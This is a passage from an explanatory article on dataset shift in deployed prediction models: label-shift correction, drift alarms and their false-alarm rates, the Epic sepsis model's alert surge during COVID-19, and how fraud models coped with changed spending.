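Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid this problem by using the model's error rates instead of its probabilities. They imagine a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January, and ask what the real rate of pneumonia is. In a pure prevalence shift, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f stay the same, so only a change in the prevalence π can change the flag rate q:

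q = sπ + f(1 − π), and therefore π = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the worked example, a flag rate of 11% gives (11 − 5) / (80 − 5), which is again 8%. With more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues put the error rates in a confusion matrix, which records how often the model assigns each class to cases of each true class. They then solve one equation per class by inverting the matrix, so the matrix must be invertible. The old data must also have contained every class. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the model flags true cases and non-cases at different rates. The method works even if the model is otherwise biased or badly calibrated.

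The estimate is less precise for a weak model, because s and f are then close together and the formula divides by a small number. It is also less precise with fewer cases. With 1,000 new cases instead of 100,000, chance variation in the flag rate alone makes the estimate of 8% uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points in either direction. When a condition is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate greatly distorts the estimate. If the false-positive rate is 6% but the institution believes it is 5%, a prevalence of 2% will look like 3.3%.

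A change in the inputs can make the method's prevalence estimate badly wrong. If a new scanner gives non-cases slightly higher scores, the flag rate can reach 11% while the prevalence stays at 2%, as in the earlier example, and the formula again gives 8%. A hospital that trusted this figure and lowered its cutoff to hold the risk level constant would increase its false flags from 9,400 to about 23,000 but find fewer than 250 additional true cases.

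Repeating the calculation at a second cutoff can sometimes reveal the mistake. The table uses a higher cutoff that originally flagged 50% of true cases and 0.65% of non-cases.

| | Prevalence rises to 8% | Prevalence stays at 2%, non-cases score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate at the original cutoff | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Prevalence estimated from it | 8% | 8% |
| Flag rate at the higher cutoff | 4.6% | 2.6% |
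| Prevalence estimated from it | 8% | 3.9% |

After a pure prevalence shift, both cutoffs give the same prevalence estimate. Here the new scanner makes them disagree, so the hospital should not trust either estimate. Agreement is weaker evidence that only prevalence has changed, because some input shifts can look like a prevalence shift at both cutoffs. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, researchers have mostly tested methods for estimating prevalence under pure prevalence shift, where they are most likely to work.

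### Error rates that did not carry over

*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example in which the error rates changed along with the prevalence. GitHub Actions is a service that automatically builds and tests software according to a configuration file called a workflow. The study tested whether AI models can find defects in these files, such as a job without a time limit. One model, Jev 1.13, scores each pair of a file and a possible defect from 0 to 1, and the researchers used a cutoff of 0.5.

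On a benchmark of 1,710 pairs, half of them true cases, the model had a sensitivity of 72.5%, a false-positive rate of 9.5% and a precision of 88.5%. The researchers then tested it on 874 pairs from 46 other files, where 31.5% were true cases. If the error rates had stayed the same, precision would have fallen to 77.9%. It fell further, to 71.7%, because the false-positive rate rose to 14.9%. Sensitivity also rose, to 81.8%, which alone would have brought precision to about 80%. Lowering the cutoff would also have raised both rates, but the cutoff stayed at 0.5.

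Without the true labels, the error would have been larger. The model flagged 35.9% of the new pairs. Putting this figure and the old error rates into the formula gives an estimated prevalence of 42% and precision of about 85%. That precision implies about 15 wrong flags in every 100, but there were 28.

The two sets differed in more than prevalence. The benchmark contained only pairs on which an older rule-based detector and human annotators agreed, which probably made it easier, and the two sets had different mixes of defects. The second set is also small, with files from only 23 software projects, so its exact rates are uncertain. But a hospital that moves from a vendor's test data to its own patients also faces differences beyond prevalence.

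Tuning the cutoff on the benchmark did not help on the 46 other files either. In a cross-validated test on the benchmark, lower cutoffs of around 0.25 raised the model's F1 score from 79.7% to 85.4%. On the other files, a cutoff of 0.26 chosen from the whole benchmark lowered the F1 score from 76.4% to about 73%, because precision fell more than sensitivity rose. Godau and colleagues had found the same with medical images when only the prevalence changed.

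### Alarms that don't wait for outcomes

Outcomes would reveal such problems, but they can arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a model that scores 300 cases a day while its inputs gradually change, with an alarm that sounds when precision drops by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm sounded soon after performance began to decline. When they were a week late, it lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. When they were a month late, it never sounded, but the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so outcomes arrived for at most the first few days of cases.

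Other alarms therefore compare recent inputs or model outputs with older ones. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested this idea on two public chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026). They altered images in ten ways, including blur, noise and lower contrast, at three strengths each, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. An alarm based on the models' internal features, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, detected 97% of the changes, while one based on the outputs detected 52%. Each also sounded in one or two of every 30 comparisons between unaltered sets of images, so a hospital that ran the test daily could expect one or two false alarms a month from each.

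The more sensitive alarm, which was based on the network's internal features, also reacted to changes that made no difference. Badea and colleagues altered those features in directions that the network's last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. This alarm sounded in all six tests, while the alarm based on outputs never sounded. Changes that do affect the outputs can also be harmless, since calibration error fell in 22 of 60 comparisons across the altered images.

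The best warning signal depended on the type of harm. The average shift in the output probabilities best predicted increases in the Brier score, a measure of how far the probabilities are from the actual outcomes. It predicted losses in AUROC less well than guessing the average loss did, and a signal based on internal features predicted them best. The two X-ray models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's minimum of 0.75, but two better models gave the same result when only the internal features changed. The study did not measure how long the alarms take to respond to a gradual change.

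Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used real changes over time. They trained a model to predict deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They then used an alarm that compared the model's outputs across groups and periods. The alarm found no shift between earlier data and the pandemic period as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when the window was 14 days. Averaging over a long period can therefore hide a brief shift, but a short window leaves fewer cases for each comparison.

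The alarm also did not go off when two of the hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. It did go off when another hospital changed how many blood tests it ordered for heart failure and for clots. The AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 after this change. A hospital that only recorded new equipment would have missed the change in ordering.

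### False alarms and small samples

Banks and other institutions often use the population stability index to look for changes in the inputs. It sorts the values of an input into bins, usually ten, and compares the share p of recent cases in each bin with the share r of reference cases:

index = sum over the bins of (p − r) × ln(p / r).

A common rule is to sound an alarm above 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested the rule on census data over 30 days in which nothing changed except the random choice of cases. With 50 cases a day, the alarm sounded on all 30 days. With 100 cases it sounded on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on an average of 1.6. With 300 or more, there were no false alarms.

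Under the formula, with ten bins and a large reference sample, chance differences alone produce an average index of about 9 divided by the number of recent cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, which is close to the limit, and 0.045 for 200. A small hospital that copied the rule from a large bank could therefore get an alarm every day by chance.

Other tests had fewer false alarms with small samples, but some detected very little. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one in 30 unchanged days on average at every sample size. It also detected a large shift in people's ages on up to 90% of days. A more elaborate test, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms too, but with default settings it missed nearly all the shifts Singh introduced.

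Choosing an alarm limit from past data does not always work. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated patients and used a cumulative sum chart to monitor the gap in error rates between groups of them. This chart adds up small deviations over time and sounds an alarm when the total passes a limit. At one setting, 48 runs produced 27 false alarms and 8 missed shifts. The results depended much more on the random draw of patients than on the disease, so a limit that suited one set of patients often failed for another.

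In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested similar charts with two commercial chest X-ray products at two large British hospital organisations. The maker of the monitoring service led the study. Each type of finding had two charts, one to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output and one to detect a halving. The researchers used 5,000 simulated runs to set each chart's limit so that the probability of a false alarm was about 5%. Ten types of finding would require 20 charts, and if their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%.

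The charts showed few changes, but the study did not measure the products' accuracy, so it can't establish whether the few alarms were right or whether the charts missed other changes. The method suits hospitals that buy closed products because the vendor doesn't have to reveal any internal features. It uses only the products' outputs and a separate image model that checks the X-rays.

An alarm should ideally ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method based on disagreement between predictive models. They report low false-positive rates under harmless shifts and tested the method on a large hospital dataset and standard benchmarks.

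### A second model that predicts a fraud model's errors

Fraud labels often take one to six months to arrive, because customers have to dispute payments and banks have to investigate. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, describes a second model trained to predict when a fraud model will be wrong. It receives the same data as the fraud model and estimates the probability of an error on each case. The number of flagged cases where it predicts an error serves as an estimate of the number of false flags. An alarm sounds if this number or the ratio of false to true flags rises more than 25% above a baseline, or if the share of fraud value detected falls by more than 25%.

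The test used nine months of data from a payment network in two sets, one with over 3 million transactions a month and the other with about 5 million accounts. The fraud model was trained on the first two months and the second model on the third, leaving six for testing. In both sets, the system raised an alarm in the fourth test month. Alarms based on the distribution of inputs or on the fraud model's uncertainty came in the fifth or sixth.

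The second model estimated the rise in false flags fairly well. Between the first and last test months, false flags rose by 201% for transactions and 173% for accounts, and the estimates were 170% and 144%. It did worse on the share of fraud value detected, which fell by 56% for transactions and 32% for accounts, against estimated falls of 34% and 51%. The published formula for estimating this share divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a payment network wouldn't know until the labels arrived.

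Individual predictions were less reliable than the totals. About a third of the errors the second model predicted were not errors, and it missed about a third of the real ones. These two kinds of mistake can cancel out in a monthly total, so the totals are accurate enough to trigger an alarm, but the individual predictions are not accurate enough for deciding which customers' payments to release.

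The fraud model's performance declined sharply in both datasets, so the study provides no false-alarm rate. An alarm that always sounded in the fourth month would have done just as well. A fair comparison would also need months in which customers' behaviour changed but the model kept working.

### Stored data and live use

The payment study also shows how stored data can make a system look faster than it would be in live use. The second model learned from the fraud model's errors in month 3, and the alarm sounded in month 7. In live use, the labels for month 3 would have arrived between months 4 and 9. If the company had waited for the slowest labels, it could not have trained the second model until month 9, after the alarm was supposed to sound. It could have trained the model earlier on incomplete labels, but the study did not test how well that works.

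When researchers resample data to change the prevalence, drawing more images of one class, they keep the mix of images within each class the same. These experiments can measure how much the correction helps under that condition, but not how often real changes meet it. The 46 workflow files, which nobody had altered to make the test harder, did not meet that condition.

Stored data also keep the product fixed, while a vendor can update an online model at any time. Gheyi and colleagues ran one of OpenAI's models on files before and after making edits that should not affect the defects, such as adding comments or changing the indentation. Its F1 score changed by only 0.6 percentage points, but 54 of 1,710 answers changed. Adding one neutral comment moved a score from 0.03 to 0.76. The model had given identical scores in three earlier runs, but the new run took place a day later, and the researchers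 could not rule out an update in between. A hospital or bank that uses an online model faces the same uncertainty unless the vendor discloses every change.

Records may also disappear before anyone examines an alarm. The monitoring service in the British hospital study kept its raw data for 30 days. At one of the two organisations, the researchers extracted the data too late, so they could not report the input checks or the charts of the products' outputs.

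Finally, experiments on stored data leave out what happens after an alarm. In a live hospital, staff have to investigate it, and treatment that follows a correct flag can change the outcome that later serves as the label. People may also change how they use the product. Luis and colleagues asked readers at both organisations to accept or reject the products' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one organisation. At the other it rose over time, although no vendor had updated either product, and the researchers interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing overreliance.

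## Hospital alerts during COVID-19

Within a few weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were in hospital, but the models that scored them stayed the same. One such model was the Epic Sepsis Model, designed to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released it in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and many hospitals set the cutoff for an alert at 5 or 6.

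### The model before the pandemic

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, using a cutoff of 6. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the study also found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and rarely caught one that staff had not noticed.

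The two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic replied that the researchers' cutoff was not properly tuned, Fierce Healthcare reports. A different cutoff would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but the low AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. The cutoff of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

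About seven in eight alerts at Michigan were therefore false before anyone there had COVID-19.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a cutoff of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

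| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

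The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43% between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it. The share of patients with an alert had been 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case. It generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

At first, the share of patients with an alert rose mainly because other patients left. In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30%, while alerts rose by only 13%. After that, the number of patients hardly changed, but alerts rose by another 44%. Even if none of the patients who left would have had an alert, their departure could have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from 410 additional alerts a day.

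### Possible causes of the increase

Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether its error rates rose. If 12% of the original 953 alerts were correct, as in the earlier Michigan test, about 114 were true alerts. Precision would then have risen to 38% if all 410 additional alerts were also correct, or fallen to 8% if none were.

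The researchers say that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. Patients recovering from planned operations mostly have low scores and no sepsis. Without them, the false-positive rate rises even if the number of false alerts does not, while precision stays the same.

An increase in sepsis is a less likely explanation for the rise in alerts if scores stayed the same among patients with sepsis and among those without it. In the Michigan test, the model flagged about a third of hospital stays with sepsis and, by calculation, about 18% of those without it. At these rates, even if every patient had sepsis, the model would flag only a third of them, less than double its usual share. The comparison is rough because the Michigan test considered whole hospital stays and left out alerts after treatment had begun, while the later study counted alerts every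 day.

COVID-19 may also have changed what the score meant. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 was often a sign of the new virus in April 2020. But viruses can cause sepsis too, so whether an alert was false for a COVID-19 patient with failing organs depends on how sepsis is defined. Wong and colleagues point out that even a correct alert may have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

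Finally, doctors' behaviour could have raised the scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspect some of the model's input data reflect clinicians' suspicions. If so, doctors who suspect infection in more of their patients, and so order more tests and drugs, would also trigger more alerts.

These explanations call for different responses. Epic intended the score to be the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours, so a cutoff of 6 should have meant a 6% risk. If the score was accurate and patients were sicker, the additional alerts were justified and the hospitals needed more staff to answer them. If fever no longer predicted sepsis as it had before, the model needed retraining.

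### How Michigan paused the alerts

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the number of sepsis alerts had become untenable, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Its clinical AI governing committee made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a medical journal letter co-written by the committee's chair.

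The letter calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, which it says fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. It gives no error rates to support this. The study of 24 hospitals, published four months later, says only that dataset shift could have caused the increase, a claim that fits the evidence better. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, worked on both papers.

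The committee could reasonably pause the alerts without knowing the cause. If nurses have no time to answer alerts, the alerts do little good even when correct. And if the model still rarely found cases that staff had missed, turning it off may have done little harm. But neither paper reports what happened to patients with sepsis during the pause, or explains why the committee didn't raise the cutoff instead.

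An automatic count of alerts, which requires no outcome data, might have revealed the problem about a week earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% in the week starting 14 days after the first case. Michigan's share may have risen sooner or later than that average.

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and to ask whether anything in their practice has recently changed. They say governance committees should make it easy to report such concerns and should tell whoever reports one what came of it. If a disease becomes more or less common, they recommend that committees monitor diagnoses, accuracy and calibration, then recalibrate the model and retrain it if necessary. For a new disease, the options depend on the cause of the problem and include turning the model off temporarily.

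Staff reports are better at revealing that a model sends too many alerts than that it sends too few, because nurses are unlikely to notice alerts they never receive. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* describes a model that identifies patients who may benefit from an early conversation about their wishes for future care. During the pandemic, the model identified far fewer high-risk patients, and the decline lasted. Patients had fewer laboratory tests at the peak of the pandemic, which may have contributed. Overall ranking and calibration did not worsen markedly, so a committee that looked only at those measures could also have missed the change.

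### Accuracy of other hospital models

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, measured a model's accuracy before and during the pandemic. They trained the model on 40,309 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the first national lockdown and 4,726 from the following weeks.

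The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, while average precision, a summary of precision across all cutoffs, rose. Fewer people came in with wounds and other injuries, so a larger share of patients needed admission, which raised precision. With sensitivity held at 75% in both periods, the model raised false alarms for a larger share of the patients who went home. A change in prevalence alone would have left this share and the AUROC unchanged, so something else had also changed.

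The researchers set the cutoff separately in each period to keep sensitivity at 75%. Their comparison therefore shows that the model became worse at ranking patients by risk, but not what would have happened at a fixed cutoff. Weekly AUROC figures would also have given little warning. In the first weeks of March 2020, the AUROC had not fallen by more than chance could explain, even though patients were already behaving differently.

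Epic also sells a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested it on 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients outside intensive care, between March and May 2020. Of these patients, 26% went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUROC was 0.79. At a cutoff of 68.8, the model flagged 14% of patients. Of those flagged, 74% deteriorated, but the model caught only 39% of all patients who deteriorated.

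The 74% precision is far higher than the sepsis model's 12%, but much of it comes from the high base rate. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. If only 5% of patients had deteriorated and both error rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 30%. The study has no figures from before the pandemic, so it can't show whether the model got better or worse.

The pandemic can explain only part of the decline in the precision of the risk score for US veterans. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in the score's performance between 2016 and 2018, but by 2020 it was producing about 18,000 more false flags a year than in 2016. Precision fell by 4 percentage points, and 2.6 points of that drop had already appeared among veterans scored in December 2019. The researchers followed that group for 90 days, most of which came before the pandemic disrupted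 US hospitals.

The changes in hospitals were also partly temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of models that predict deaths around the time of surgery, describes fewer planned operations and sicker patients during the first wave. After the second wave, the mix of cases had almost returned to normal, but anaesthetists had begun to record patients' general fitness more often and continued to do so. A hospital that changed its cutoff in April 2020 would have needed to recheck it within months, and restoring the old cutoff might not have been right.

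### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, before the critical Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022. The company replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. The new model combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

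*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, using data from August 2023 to March 2025. All four systems had trained the model on their own records. For each system, the researchers chose the cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cutoff | False-positive rate | Precision |
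|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. On the same visits, the old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and precision of 7% to 14%. But hospitals can't copy each other's cutoffs. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff of 37 instead of its own cutoff of 14, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

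The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own error rates, about 50% of its alerts would have been correct.

These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour at the hospital before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do, so the alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

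Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by testing the new version without showing its scores to clinicians. They used 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, whose patients were also in the 2021 alert study. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition used in a US hospital quality measure, 1.2% did and the AUROC was 0.94. Changing the definition can thus change the base rate even when the patients are the same. At a cutoff of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 19% of other visits, so 11% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

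The AUROC and precision figures above are for a patient's whole visit, but staff see alerts based on individual scores, which the software updates every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured performance per patient and per score on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 and precision was 14.5% when using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, compared with 0.62 and 4% when treating every score as a separate prediction. A patient who stays for a week has hundreds of chances to reach the cutoff, so a hospital with longer stays can get more false alerts even if its patients are no sicker.

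None of these tests shows how well the new version would perform after another sudden change like the one in 2020. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in weekly performance, but their data covered less than six months in 2024. Training on local records fits the model to a hospital's past patients, and a new disease could again make those patients unrepresentative of current ones.

Michigan turned its alerts back on at some point after the 2020 pause, since all four health systems in the 2026 comparison, including Michigan, used the original version's alerts until they switched to the new version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

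## Fraud and credit models during COVID-19

Lockdowns abruptly changed how people spent money. Banks had built their fraud and credit models on earlier behaviour, but they still had to decide every day which payments to stop and whom to lend to.

### How a card-fraud score works

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on one in daily use at a payment company. Security checks and simple rules first reject clearly suspect payments. The software then compares each remaining payment with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending, the usual number of payments per day and the location of recent purchases. A classifier turns the results into a probability of fraud, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments. They have time for only a few alerts a day, and may ignore further alerts if too many are false.

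Other systems act on a fixed cutoff. American Express declines a payment if the probability of fraud exceeds a threshold, and texts the customer to ask whether they made the purchase.

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators can add or remove rules themselves, but they can't edit the classifier, which changes only when it is retrained on payments whose outcome the company already knows.

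### Spending and fraud changed together

A purchase can get a high fraud score just for being unusual. Someone who had always bought food at the same shop, and in April 2020 ordered a month's supplies from a new website, looked much like a thief with a stolen card number in the data. Visa wrote in *How fraud is shifting and how to respond*, a paper for card issuers, that during the crisis "almost all spending is out-of-pattern". The paper cites a report that the number of consumers buying groceries online instead of in shops quadrupled in only eight weeks.

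Carlos Mejia, an executive at Pacific National Bank, says in PYMNTS's *How FIs Adapt Fraud Detection During Times Of Behavioral Upheaval* that comparing customers with their own 90-day histories had begun to produce false positives. If a customer's habits changed in mid-March, the history would still include some of the old habits until mid-June. Mejia recommends profiles that cover only a short recent period. These adapt sooner but contain fewer payments, so a thief's first purchases make up a larger share of what counts as normal.

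This was an input shift, and the base rate could have changed at the same time. Fraud is more common online than in shops, so Visa expected the overall rate to rise as spending moved online. But lockdowns gave criminals fewer chances to use stolen or copied cards in person. The table compares 2020 with 2019, using European figures from the European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* and Australian payments industry figures from AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan 20* (2021).

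| | Europe | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Value of card payments | −6.9% | −2.2% |
| Value of card fraud | −7.7% | +0.6% |
| Counterfeit-card fraud | −37% | −34% |
| Fraud on remote payments, mostly online | about −3% (calculated) | +3.8% |
| Fraud per 1,000 euros or dollars spent | 36 cents, almost unchanged | 58.3 cents, up from 57.6 |

The overall fraud rate barely changed, although the types of fraud shifted considerably. In Australia, online retail spending grew by 44%, far more than remote fraud, so shopping online may have become safer on average. The comparison is rough because remote payments also include travel bookings, which collapsed.

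In Britain, the value of card fraud fell by 7% while the number of cases rose by 3%, according to Choose's *Payment card fraud major cause of losses in 2020*. A fraud model scores individual payments, so the number of cases is a closer measure of its base rate than their value.

These figures mostly count fraud that succeeded, but a model's base rate also includes the attempts that banks stop. UK Finance's *Fraud* (2021) reports that unauthorised fraud on cards, cheques and remote banking caused losses of £783.8 million in 2020, 5% less than in 2019, and that banks prevented another £1.6 billion. Attempted fraud was therefore worth about three times the losses, and it could have risen without losses rising if banks had stopped more of it.

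The evidence on fraud attempts is mixed. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sponsored the UK Finance report, writes in the foreword that attack rates on its network were lower in the second half of 2020 than a year earlier. Feedzai (2020), which sells fraud-detection software, announced that COVID-19 had raised the fraud rate by 60% and reported a 34% rise in the rate of card cloning. But the official figures for counterfeit cards fell sharply. These figures measure value rather than rates, but they deserve more weight because they cover whole markets instead of one vendor's clients.

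Analysis by Experian and the National Hunter Fraud Prevention Service, published by Finextra, found that the rate of fraudulent applications for British financial products in April 2020 was 33% above the earlier monthly average. The rate for credit cards rose 17%. Part of these increases could have come from honest people applying less often.

The two kinds of shift can partly cancel out in a bank's precision. About 26 in every 100,000 European card payments were fraudulent in 2020. Suppose that a model catches 80% of frauds and flags 0.1% of genuine payments:

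| Change | True flags per million payments | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | about 1,000 | 17% |
| Fraud rate rises by 60% | 333 | about 1,000 | 25% |
| Genuine payments get flagged twice as often | 208 | about 2,000 | 9% |
| Both | 333 | about 2,000 | 14% |

If both changes happen, the number of flags nearly doubles while precision falls only slightly. A bank might then attribute the extra flags entirely to increased fraud and overlook that it is turning away twice as many genuine customers.

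### Reports of more false alarms

Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* describes fraud systems producing false positives because customers' behaviour had changed so much. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* reports "dramatically more false positives" and fewer, slower investigations because many firms had fewer staff. The two are not really independent, since Infopro Digital owns both publications and some of their wording is nearly identical. Visa wrote that the proportion of false positives "inevitably spikes", but it inferred this from unusual spending and did not measure it. None of the three gives a false-positive rate.

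This evidence is much weaker than the hospital alert counts. Wong and colleagues could compare alerts with patient numbers week by week, but no similar count of fraud flags seems to be public for any bank or card network. Official statistics from Europe, Australia and Britain measure fraud, not genuine payments that banks declined by mistake. False alarms probably rose, because the mechanism is clear and bankers and suppliers both describe it, but nobody outside the banks can tell by how much.

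The closest thing to a measurement comes from a large French bank's online card payments. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained a common type of model on payments from 2018 and 2019, then tested it on other payments from those years and on payments from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 in one country and from 0.94 to 0.76 in another. AUROC doesn't depend on the fraud rate, so a change in that rate alone can't explain the decline. They also measured how many flags were correct when the cutoff in each test was set to flag as many payments as there were frauds. In the first country, this share was about 22% for 2018 and 2019 and less than 1% for 2020 and 2021.

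These figures probably overstate what a working bank would have seen. The researchers did not retrain the model for the later period, while American Express updates its model at least once a year and the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retrains daily. The payments from the two periods also came from separate datasets, and the pandemic was not the only change over those years.

Thimonier and colleagues also tested methods that learn only what genuine payments look like. One of these was more stable, with an AUROC of about 0.62 in both periods in the first country, but it detected fraud poorly in both.

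### How American Express responded

American Express had planned to finish introducing a new fraud model, called Gen X, in March 2020. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit*, based on interviews with the company's staff, reports that spending patterns changed overnight and triggered new fraud alerts. The developers had built Gen X on pre-lockdown data too, so they decided to overhaul it instead of releasing it.

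In the meantime, the fraud risk managers manually overrode the existing model for certain types of payment that it would probably have treated as suspicious. An override works like a higher cutoff for one type of payment. It takes effect at once and needs no new outcome data, but it also lets through fraudulent payments of that type. Tech Brew does not report who approved each override, how long it lasted or how much fraud it let through.

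The overhaul took most of the year, partly because the company's cloud provider seemed to be short of capacity, and testing a single idea could take up to a month. The new model went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November, and by January 2021 it covered all 112 million cards. During the rollout, a team in Phoenix watched for problems. It expected to learn of any loss of accuracy from telephone staff, based on customers' complaints. Customers complain quickly about declined cards, but they may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks.

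### Late and missing outcomes

In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long it took to block defrauded cards in one real system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, but cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe counts a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a certain time, such as a month. A bank that counts payments as genuine too early will underestimate recent fraud.

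In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe allows about 60 days for disputes. On that schedule, a bank would not have had reliable outcomes for payments made in mid-March 2020 until mid-May. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), card fraud researchers mostly detect drift from a rising error rate, so they have to wait for those outcomes. Sethi and colleagues try to avoid the wait by predicting a model's errors.

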